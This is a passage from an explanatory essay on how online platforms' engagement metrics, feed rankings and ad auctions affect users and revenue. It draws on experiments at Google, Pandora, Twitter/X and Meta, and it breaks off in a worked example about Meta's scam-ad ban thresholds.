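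To see what this does to income, it helps to split revenue into factors. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, do this for LinkedIn with a simplified version of Google's approach. For a search engine, the split would be

revenue = queries × (ads ÷ queries) × (clicks ÷ ads) × (revenue ÷ clicks).

Suppose the company shows 10% more ads per query. If nothing else changes, revenue rises by 10%, and a test that ends before people adapt will measure roughly that increase. Over the next few months, users learn to ignore some of the ads, and clicks per ad fall by 12%. Revenue is now 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of what it was, a loss of 3.2%. The company would have broken even if clicks per ad had fallen by 9.1%. If the extra ads also lead people to make 2% fewer searches, the loss grows to 5.1%.

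Google found strong learning effects on smartphones, and over two years it cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. They also used their results to build a formula that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, because each full study took about three months and Google could not run one for every proposal.

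Three months may not be long enough for other products. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports on an experiment with almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an American internet radio service. Pandora assigned each listener to one of nine groups for 21 months, and the group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. By the end, listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a month-long test would have suggested, according to a seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019).

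Pandora later changed the ad load for more than seven million users over 18 months. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions settled in under six months. One possible reason is that people buy or cancel a subscription in a single decision but can reduce their listening gradually.

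Estimating the effect from ordinary records of who heard how many ads would be cheaper than running the long experiment, but it can mislead. Sigerson and colleagues note that researchers tried this with the Pandora data, using several standard statistical methods. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, so a company could have concluded that more ads made people listen more.

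### When long-run profit protects users

Hohnhold and colleagues conclude that equating more ads with more money is "misguided when taking the long view". The same argument could apply well beyond advertising. Annoyed users will ignore a company's ads, visit less or leave, so a company that plans far enough ahead will treat its users well out of self-interest. Google's mobile ads, Facebook's notifications and YouTube's demotion of trashy videos all fit this account.

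The argument holds only if annoying users eventually loses the company more money than it gains, which is often not the case. LinkedIn controls its ad load by setting a minimum gap between ads in the feed, normally six. Yan and colleagues tested gaps from three to nine, with about a million members in each group. After three months, members who saw ads more often had become somewhat less likely to click on them. But this learnt effect was much smaller than the immediate effect, and more ads still brought in more revenue. The gain might not last, because most of the long-term effects were still growing when the team published.

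*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes an even larger gain, in a search tool for finding apps. Revenue per user was 43% higher in the group with the most ad slots than in the control group. Fewer people used the tool, but the number of users would have had to fall by about 30% to cancel out the gain. The people who stayed made 3.3% more searches each, probably because ads had pushed the app they wanted down the page and they had to search again. A team that counted searches per user as engagement would have recorded this as an improvement, as it might have with Bing's worsened results.

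A company can also profit from annoying users if it sells them a way to avoid the annoyance. Pandora offered a subscription without ads, and the experimenters found that hearing more ads led some listeners to buy it. Such a company has less reason to worry when people grow tired of its free version.

The company also has to wait for long-term effects to appear. Cunningham and colleagues noted that platforms typically judge their teams over 6 to 12 months. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to finish adjusting, and the fall in activity in Facebook's holdout appeared somewhere between one month and two years. A manager could therefore meet this year's target with a change that loses money later, perhaps after the manager has moved to another job. Short tests also include too few occasional visitors, and at LinkedIn the response to ads changed most over time among less active members.

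Fewer ads are not always better for users. *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) studied a search engine that made ads less prominent for some of its 3.3 million US test users. Judging by their behaviour, people on average preferred more prominent ads. Newer websites were also more likely to advertise, so the ads may have helped people discover sites that the ordinary results ranked too low. At least at the levels of advertising tested, the company's interest in showing ads matched users' interest in finding things.

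### What retention leaves out

Even a perfectly patient company would maximise its own long-term income, usually through retention. Retention partly reflects how users feel, since people who dislike a service often leave. But they may also stay because their friends are there or because they have a habit they would like to break. If a change makes these people less happy but they visit just as often, the company loses nothing, and even a two-year retention experiment will give it no reason to undo the change.

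Pinterest has tried to train its recommender for long-term engagement. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the service on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became regulars, with at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. People who saved images or browsed from one image to related ones were more likely to become regulars. Those who clicked lightly on many different topics were less likely to, after adjusting for how much each person had seen.

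The engineers also found that the typical wait before the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after briefer ones. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Keen users would both stay longer and return sooner whatever Pinterest did. The engineers then rewarded the ranking models for the promising kinds of behaviour, and both engagement and retention improved in A/B tests.

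This is an improvement on counting clicks, and the new rewards also penalise images that people open and abandon within a second. But the engineers looked for signals that predict whether people will come back. Someone who spends an evening following a trail of related images, which the engineers call a "rabbit hole", may be delighted with what they found or may regret the time they spent. Pinterest would see the same saves and the same return visit in both cases.

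Researchers can measure something closer to users' interests. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes a study of Facebook, which has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of ads since 2013. In 2022 the researchers surveyed more than 53,000 users with and without ads, and used choices with real incentives to measure how much they valued Facebook. They found no statistically significant difference in how much the two groups valued it. This is decent evidence that Facebook's ads do little harm to its average user, although the survey could not include anyone the ads had already driven away.

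Few companies judge everyday changes by their effect on satisfaction or well-being, for both commercial and statistical reasons. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking seldom affect either enough for a typical experiment to detect. Companies record every visit but survey only a few users, so they can detect smaller changes in usage than in satisfaction.

Suppose a test has five million users in each group, about half of whom visit on a given day. A difference in daily visits of about 0.06 percentage points would be statistically significant. If 5,000 people in each group also answer a survey, and about half say they are satisfied, the difference in satisfaction would have to reach about 2 points to be significant. A change that raises daily visits by 0.1 points and lowers satisfaction by 1 point would therefore probably show a clear gain in visits and no significant effect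 on satisfaction, and a company following its usual rule would launch it.

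## When what people click differs from what they say they want

A company that judges its product by how often people visit may launch changes that lead people to use it more but like it less. This can only happen if people regularly do things online that they wouldn't choose on reflection, such as scrolling past midnight. That is plausible but harder to demonstrate, because researchers have to compare what people do with what they say, and both are imperfect evidence.

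### Crisps, salad and the divided user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly eats almost a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest would rather the host moved it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill, but the host would have had only the same nearly empty bowl to judge by.

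Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who goes through a feed one item at a time and has an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability *p*, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, an item hooks the impulsive side and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay.

The reflective side gets a value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. After each item it stays interested with probability *q*, so it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side may keep the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which cost *W* each and bring no benefit. For a whole visit,

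items seen = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If that value would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

If *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.75, the reflective side wants four items per visit. The table shows what happens with these values as the platform makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items seen per visit | Value to the user |
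|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that counted only items would see steady progress from 4 to 8, and then the user would leave. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

Suppose the platform instead makes its content interesting for longer, so that *q* rises to 0.8 while *p* stays at zero. The user sees 5 items and gets a value of 5. With *p* at 0.5 in the table, the user also sees 5 items but gets a value of only 3. An A/B test that measured the length of visits would score the two changes equally, although raising *q* made the user better off and raising *p* made them worse off.

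Moreish content isn't always bad for people, because the items that hook them may also be the ones they enjoy. If *v* equals 2 + *p* in the same example, the value of a visit rises from 4 to a peak of 5 when *p* reaches 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.88 and the user sees between 11 and 12 items. A platform that maximised items per visit would keep raising *p* past 0.5 and stop only when the user was about to quit.

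People in the model leave only when a visit is worth less than nothing to them, so the company can learn very little from a steady number of visitors about how much they benefit. The model also relies on people being able to judge whether a visit will be worth it. Someone who always underestimates how long they will stay could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

The platform in this model wants its users to be happy but misreads them, so a public broadcaster with no advertising could make the same mistake. Commercial incentives matter more to whether a company corrects it. If a platform shows one ad per item, raising *p* from 0 to 0.8 doubles the number of ads per visit, so the company earns more because of the mistake and has less reason to investigate.

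Some evidence suggests that people use social media more than is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt (2016) and by Allcott and colleagues (2022) in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. The participants did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This fits the model but supports it only weakly, because a person can be no less happy after a few weeks without something and still have had good reasons to use it.

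The model also suggests that judging a design feature requires considering the content. Autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, saves effort for someone who wanted another video, but it removes a moment when someone who, on reflection, has had enough might have left.

### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

To find out whether people want what they click on, a platform has to ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid them while recording. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the person followed.

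Comparing the ranked feed with recent tweets from the accounts a user follows is important because angry people may follow angry accounts. If the ranked feed is angrier than those tweets, the user's choice of accounts can't be the whole explanation.

Participants then read the tweets from both lists in random order. For each one, they reported how its author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility towards the other political side, which the paper calls the out-group, and how it affected their view of each side.

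The differences in the table are expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
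| Hostility towards the reader's or author's opponents (out-group animosity) | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see similar tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see similar tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

People felt more of every emotion the survey asked about when they read the ranked feed. The researchers had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back. Twitter's ranking seems to have favoured tweets that provoked a strong response of any kind, although among political tweets the response was mostly anger.

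Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. People in the audit also said they preferred the ranked tweets overall, so it is an exaggeration to say that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want. But the preference was tiny, considering that Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet and the alternative just sorted tweets by time. When the tweets were political, people preferred the ones from the chronological feed.

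Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

One drawback was that almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets that attacked the other side were about as common as before. A platform that ranked by what people say they want could therefore make its feed more pleasant by showing people fewer posts from their political opponents.

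The researchers partly fixed the problem by changing how they broke ties. Many tweets had the same score, and the first version chose between them at random. When the researchers chose the less hostile tweet instead, the feed had much less hostility and didn't favour the reader's own side. This is encouraging, but someone at the platform would have to decide that hostility is bad, because users' answers alone did not establish that.

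Twenty tweets is a small pool, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked about half of them. Users might have liked civil posts from their opponents if there had been more to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and some may have tired of answering the same questions about every tweet.

### Replies as a signal of approval

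The audit shows that engagement and approval can diverge, but it doesn't identify which kinds of engagement cause the gap. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked at likes, reposts and replies separately. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model judged which values each post expressed.

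People mostly followed accounts whose posts matched their own values (average correlation 0.30). Among posts from those accounts, however, X's ranking tended to promote the ones expressing values that people cared about less (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

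Likes and reposts matched people's stated values reasonably well, but replies barely did, with a correlation of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. People often reply to a post because they disagree with it, and the formula that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply as much weight as 27 likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which a user argues with a post, the ranking software treats the argument as interest and finds more posts of the same kind, and the user argues with those too.

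If they are right, part of the problem is easier to fix than the model of the divided user implies. X could give more weight to likes and less to replies without surveying anyone.

The evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. They also say the loop still needs experimental testing. And a person's values are not the same as their reading preferences. Someone may care most about kindness and still not want a feed full of posts about it.

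### What happens when the algorithm is off

Switching off engagement ranking can fill a feed with more posts from untrustworthy sources. Around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, a team of academics working with Meta, moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a mostly chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that over the next three months these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

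In 2016, Twitter began keeping a group of users on a chronological feed. A 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users on the algorithmic feed, but the posts they did see were about 8% more likely to be what Twitter called "marginally abusive".

These results don't necessarily contradict the audit by Milli and colleagues, in which the chronological feed was calmer, because a post can be untrustworthy without being angry. When the experimenters removed the ranking, they also removed at least some of the terms that push down clickbait and other low-quality posts. The experiments compare a chronological feed with a company's whole ranking system, so they don't show what engagement ranking would do without the quality terms.

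Guess and colleagues found that chronological feeds had no measurable effect on political attitudes or on affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike supporters of the other party. Researchers still dispute what the 2020 experiments showed, but at the least the results count against the idea that a few months of chronological feeds would reduce political hostility. The experiments can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and publishers would then have a reason to write different posts.

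A later experiment on X offers another possible explanation for the null result. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Both feeds were standard app settings, so the team did not need X's help. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one.

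People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more, by 0.14 standard deviations on a combined measure. Their opinions on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the other way had no significant effect on opinions, and neither switch changed affective polarisation.

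The difference between the two directions may come from whom people follow. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, and some users who saw them began to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts still appear in a chronological feed after the ranking is turned off. An experiment that only turns the ranking off, like the one on Facebook, could therefore find no effect even if the ranking had already influenced people.

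The Twitter audit may have understated the total effect of the ranking. Milli and colleagues treated the accounts a person follows as that person's own choice, while acknowledging that the ranking influences that choice over time. If it does so in the way Gauthier and colleagues found, the recent tweets in the audit already reflected some of the ranking's influence.

X's feed may favour conservative posts because its owner, Elon Musk, wanted it to, or because the ranking rewards engagement and those posts drew more reactions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company.

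### What a calmer feed costs

A platform can adjust its usual ranking without removing it altogether. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranking but moved certain political posts down. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the changed ranking in use for the last seven.

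People who saw fewer of these posts became warmer towards the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of them became colder by 2.5 points. Removing the posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4, according to short surveys in the feed. These emotional effects had gone by the final survey, so they were probably brief. Most participants didn't notice any change, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

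Piccardi and colleagues found that showing people fewer hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on how often they visited, liked or reposted. They took this to suggest that a platform could make the change without losing much engagement. However, people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts and reposted 0.46%, compared with 5.0% and 0.74% in the control group. With only 727 participants, differences of this size could easily be chance, but they could also be real, and a company would be alarmed to see likes fall by a sixth.

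Companies care about much smaller losses in engagement than researchers can detect. There is also reason to expect some loss. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, which found that toxic posts cause people to engage more.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people over six months spanning the 2024 US election. Some rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or careful reasoning, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Others replaced political posts with ones that both parties might appreciate or that challenged stereotypes about the parties. Another added news from reliable sources.

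Averaged over all five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X suggests that its ranking was not already the best possible one for holding attention, since outsiders with a browser extension could improve on it.

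This weakens the common assumption that a feed better for society must earn less. X may have had poor weights, which would not be surprising, since platforms can test only a few combinations. But extra seconds on a desktop computer do not necessarily mean extra revenue, and most people use social media on their phones, where the experiment could not change the feed.

Across the five rankings, users reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.04 standard deviations. Most of this drop came from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. The ranking that moved constructive posts up and insults down reduced polarisation without a significant drop in reported experience.

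None of the rankings had a detectable effect on well-being, and Gauthier and colleagues found none on life satisfaction when they switched X's feed. The order of a feed may make little difference to people's lives, even if they dislike particular posts. Or the effect may be too small to detect without far more participants.

### Why survey answers can mislead too

Kleinberg and colleagues treat what a person's reflective side wants as what the person really wants. That is reasonable for the guest with the crisps, but it isn't always right. Someone who says they would rather read long articles than watch dog videos may be describing the person they would like to be, and may get real pleasure from the videos.

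People can also value things they dislike seeing. A report from a famine may upset readers who would still be sorry to have missed it. If a survey asks whether they want more posts like it, they might well say no. The added news in the experiment by Stray and colleagues may be an example, because people reported worse experiences with it but became less hostile to the other party. However, it didn't measurably improve their knowledge of the news, which weakens the case for showing it to them anyway.

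Economists have long preferred to study what people do, partly because survey answers often fail to predict behaviour. Reflection also doesn't reliably make people more open-minded. Milli and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Agan and colleagues, who studied Facebook posts by people of the same race or religion as the user. Ranking by engagement showed users more of these posts, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. When Milli and colleagues looked at political groups on Twitter, stated preferences favoured the user's own side instead.

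What users say they want also depends on what they are asked. Platforms have asked users whether a post was worth their time, whether they want to see more like it, and whether it is "good for the world". A user could easily say yes to the first two questions about a funny video and no to the third. In 2020 Facebook found that its most widely seen posts got fewer "good for the world" answers and more "bad for the world" ones than the average post, according to an internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite. That doesn't show that people regretted seeing the popular posts.

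Companies can still learn things from surveys that they can't learn from clicks. A small minority of users produces most of the likes and comments on a platform, while a survey can sample from all users. A company can also use a survey to ask why someone liked a post. A like on a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony might be for the singer, the ceremony or the dress, and a platform that guesses wrong will fill the feed with posts about the wrong one.

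The platform staff at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop agreed that adding predicted survey answers to a ranking formula can increase retention. A company therefore has a commercial reason to give users' stated preferences some weight. If it cares only about retention, it will stop increasing that weight when retention stops rising, even if users say they want the feed to change further.

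## How an advertising auction ranks ads

Platforms usually leave revenue out of the formula that ranks ordinary posts but include it directly in the one that ranks ads. Facebook, Instagram and Google Search auction advertising space each time a user opens a feed or types a query. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Meta runs billions of these auctions a day. The highest bid doesn't always win, because the platform also considers how the user is likely to respond.

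### From bid to price

Suppose someone opens Instagram and there is room for one ad. Meta's software starts with the eligible ads, those whose advertisers want to reach people like this user and still have money to spend. Each ad has a bid, the most its advertiser will pay for an action such as a click or a purchase. Advertisers can set bids themselves, but Meta usually sets them automatically, according to Jon Loomer's guide for advertisers, *How to win the Meta ad auction*. By default, Meta tries to get as many of the chosen actions as the budget allows.

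A model then predicts how likely the user is to take the action, using the kinds of content that the person has engaged with before. Meta calls this prediction the estimated action rate. It also scores the ad's relevance and quality. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the formula as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality.

Here are two invented ads:

| | Bid | Chance of action | Bid × chance | Quality | Total value |
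|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | $20 | 1% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Ad B | $50 | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ad A wins, although B's bid is two and a half times as high. Multiplying the bid by the chance of action gives the expected payment. If both advertisers paid their full bids, Meta would earn an average of 20 cents each time it showed A and 15 cents each time it showed B.

Quality is on the same scale, so it works like a bonus in cents. If B's quality were 0.08, B would win with a total of 0.23, and Meta would give up about 5 cents of expected income to show the better ad. Meta has a financial reason to do this, because Google's experiments on ads blindness found that people who see poor ads become less willing to click on later ones.

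In a common type of auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. For Ad A, that is the bid *b* at which

*b* × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.20,

or $18. If A's quality rose to 0.05, the price would fall to $15, so advertisers have a reason to make better ads.

Google orders search ads by a score called Ad Rank. Google's *The ad auction* lists the score's main components, including the bid, the quality of the ad and the website it links to, and the context of the search. Google says advertisers often pay less than their bid, and *About Ad Rank* adds that better ads often cost less per click. Google doesn't publish a full formula, but a simple version would multiply the bid by the chance of a click.

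### The advertiser's goal becomes the objective

An advertiser on Facebook also chooses a goal for its ads, such as reaching as many people as possible, bringing visitors to its website, or making sales. Meta's developer guide *Bidding* calls this an optimization goal. The choice determines which action Meta's model predicts, so the advertiser partly sets the system's objective.

Suppose a shoe shop can show its ad to Anna or Ben. Anna clicks on 5% of such ads but buys after 0.1% of them, while Ben clicks on 2% and buys after 0.5%. If the shop bids $1 per click, showing the ad is worth 5 cents for Anna and 2 cents for Ben. If it bids $20 per purchase, showing the ad is worth 2 cents for Anna and 10 cents for Ben. The ad therefore reaches different people depending on the goal, and a shop that uses clicks as a proxy for sales will pay to reach people who click often but rarely buy.

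The model predicts whether people will act, regardless of whether acting is good for them. If a lender pays for completed loan applications, the model will learn to identify people who are likely to apply, some of whom may already have more debt than they can manage. The quality score could offset this, but only if it reflects the problem and has enough weight to change which ad wins.

### Neutral targeting, unequal audiences

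An advertiser can ask Meta to show a job ad to every adult in a city and still reach mostly men. Ali and colleagues tested this in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by running Facebook ads with inclusive targeting. Ads for timber jobs went mostly to men and ads for supermarket cashiers mostly to women, and some audiences also differed by race. They found that both an ad's content and the advertiser's budget contributed to the skew.

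An ad's content affects who sees it because Facebook predicts which groups will find it relevant. Suppose a job ad has a $20 bid and a quality of 0.02, and the model predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women will click. The ad scores 0.26 for men and 0.18 for women. If the strongest rival always scores 0.20, the job ad wins every auction to reach a man and none to reach a woman. Rivals' scores vary in practice, so the split would be less extreme, but an auction can turn a modest difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees the ad.

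An advertiser's budget affects who sees its ad because some people cost more to reach. If 1,000 showings cost $12 for women and $8 for men because more advertisers want to reach women, and 1% of showings to each group lead to a click, then a click costs $1.20 from a woman and 80 cents from a man. Software that seeks the most clicks for the money will spend a small budget on men, and will reach many women only if the budget is large enough to use up the cheaper showings.

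Neither mechanism requires anyone to intend discrimination. The predictions may even be accurate, but a woman who would have applied for the timber job still loses the chance to apply if she never sees the ad.

In June 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case accusing it of breaking the Fair Housing Act. It paid a penalty of about $115,000, the most the law allowed, and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. Its new system compares the people who see an ad with the people the advertiser targeted, and adjusts delivery if the two groups differ too much by sex or estimated race.

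Basileal Imana and colleagues audited the system in 2025 and found that it reduced the differences. But advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers also criticised the settlement for counting how often each group saw an ad rather than how many people in each group saw it. A platform could improve that count by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women.

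In an earlier audit, Imana and two colleagues compared ads for similar delivery-driving jobs at two companies, one with mostly male drivers and the other with mostly female ones. Facebook's ad delivery reflected the difference between the workforces, while LinkedIn's didn't. The contrast suggests that a platform can sell job ads without this kind of skew.

### Rules that the seller can adjust

Advertisers choose their own bids in an auction, but the seller sets the rules, and some rules raise the price even if every bid stays the same.

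Google's *Ad Rank thresholds* explains that an ad must reach a minimum score to compete, which Google sets separately for each auction. The minimum is higher for low-quality ads and for positions near the top of the page. It helps users when it keeps out poor ads.

A minimum score can also raise prices. Suppose an ad's score is its bid times its chance of a click. Advertiser A bids $2 with a 10% chance, and advertiser B bids $3 with a 5% chance. A wins by 0.20 to 0.15 and pays $1.50 a click, just enough to match B's score. If the seller sets a minimum score of 0.18, A has to pay $1.80 a click to meet it.

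The seller can also reduce the influence of the click predictions, a technique known as squashing. One way is to use

score = bid × (chance of a click)^*s*,

with *s* between 0 and 1. A lower *s* brings a runner-up with a less clickable ad closer to the winner, who then has to pay more to stay ahead. With the same two advertisers and no minimum score, the results are:

| *s* | Winner | Price per click | Expected income per showing |
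|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $1.50 | 15.0 cents |
| 0.7 | A | $1.85 | 18.5 cents |
| 0.5 | B | $2.83 | 14.1 cents |

At 0.7, users see the same ad and the seller earns 23% more. At 0.5, the less relevant ad wins and the seller earns less than it did originally.

Google also tells advertisers that two ads with similar scores have a similar chance of winning the position. An advertiser only slightly ahead may therefore lose the position quite often, which gives it a reason to bid more than it would otherwise need to.

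In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled, in a case brought by the US government, that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text ads. He found that Google had raised the price of text ads by squashing, randomising close auctions and charging more for ads with extra features. Google made the increases in small steps that advertisers could mistake for ordinary fluctuations, and it didn't consider what rivals such as Bing charged.

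Google argued that its ads had improved, so advertisers were getting more for their money. That may well be true, and advertisers can pay more per click without being worse off. But advertisers who gain more from each click can raise their own bids, so better ads alone don't explain rules that charge more for the same bids. A smaller search engine could adopt the same rules, but its advertisers could leave more easily.

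### Scam ads in Meta's auction

Fraudsters can do well in an advertising auction. Someone who takes thousands of dollars from each victim can afford a high bid, and an ad that promises easy money may get plenty of clicks.

In late 2024, Meta staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* reported the projection in November 2025, using internal documents from the previous four years. Staff also estimated that Meta's platforms showed 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

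Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate ads and that Meta had later found the true share to be lower, but he declined to give a new figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. But user reports are an imperfect measure, because people who get no response may stop reporting, and staff estimated in 2023 that Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

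Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and Reuters found that Meta bans an advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some big-spending "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active.

In 2024, Meta introduced "penalty bids", which make suspected fraudsters below the 95% line pay more to win an auction. Meta's exact method isn't public, but suppose it counts only three quarters of a suspect's bid. A scam ad with a $30 bid, a 1% chance of action and a quality of 0.02 faces a rival that scores 0.20. The scammer wins either way, but the penalty raises the price per action from $18 to $24, because three quarters of $24 is $18. If the scammer had bid $20 for the same ad, the penalty would have made it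 lose.

Meta therefore shows fewer scam ads but earns more from each one that remains. The remaining scam advertisers are likely to be those who make the most money from each victim, since they can best afford the higher price. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If that is right, the penalty didn't make Meta more money overall, though it probably cost Meta less than banning the same advertisers would have.

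People who click on a scam ad are also likely to see more scam ads, as Meta staff noted. This follows from the formula, because if a click raises the model's estimate of the person's chance of clicking similar ads from 0.5% to 2%, the expected payment from showing them another one quadruples.

Meta's tools can also make a misleading ad more persuasive. For an article collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought ads offering a return of 10% a week. Meta's software suggested ten variants, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", and offered to test them all and spend his money on whichever did best. He declined, but his original ads reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen enquiries. Optimising for responses does not penalise false promises unless the software's makers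 add a penalty.

### How a revenue limit changes a fraud filter

A threshold of 95% may reflect concern for honest businesses that would suffer from a mistaken ban. It may also reflect the money that suspected fraudsters bring in. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is fraudulent, *h* the harm that the company expects if it keeps a fraudster, *c* the cost of banning an honest business, and *r* the revenue it loses from either kind of ban. Banning is worthwhile to the company if

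*ph* > (1 − *p*)*c* + *r*,

which means that the threshold is

*p* = (*c* + *r*) / (*c* + *h*).

If *c* and *h* are both $10,000 and the company ignores revenue, it should ban anyone who is more than 50% likely to be a fraudster. If each advertiser also brings in $9,000, the threshold rises to 95%. If revenue exceeds the harm the company counts, the threshold rises above 100%, so the company never bans anyone. A company that ignored revenue would set a 95% threshold only if it considered one mistaken ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place.

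Reuters reported that the Meta team vetting questionable advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

If the limit did apply, it could override whatever threshold the team thought best. These invented figures show what Meta might lose in six months by banning more advertisers:

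| Ban advertisers at or above | Extra revenue lost | Part that came from fraudsters |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | $100 million | $92 million |
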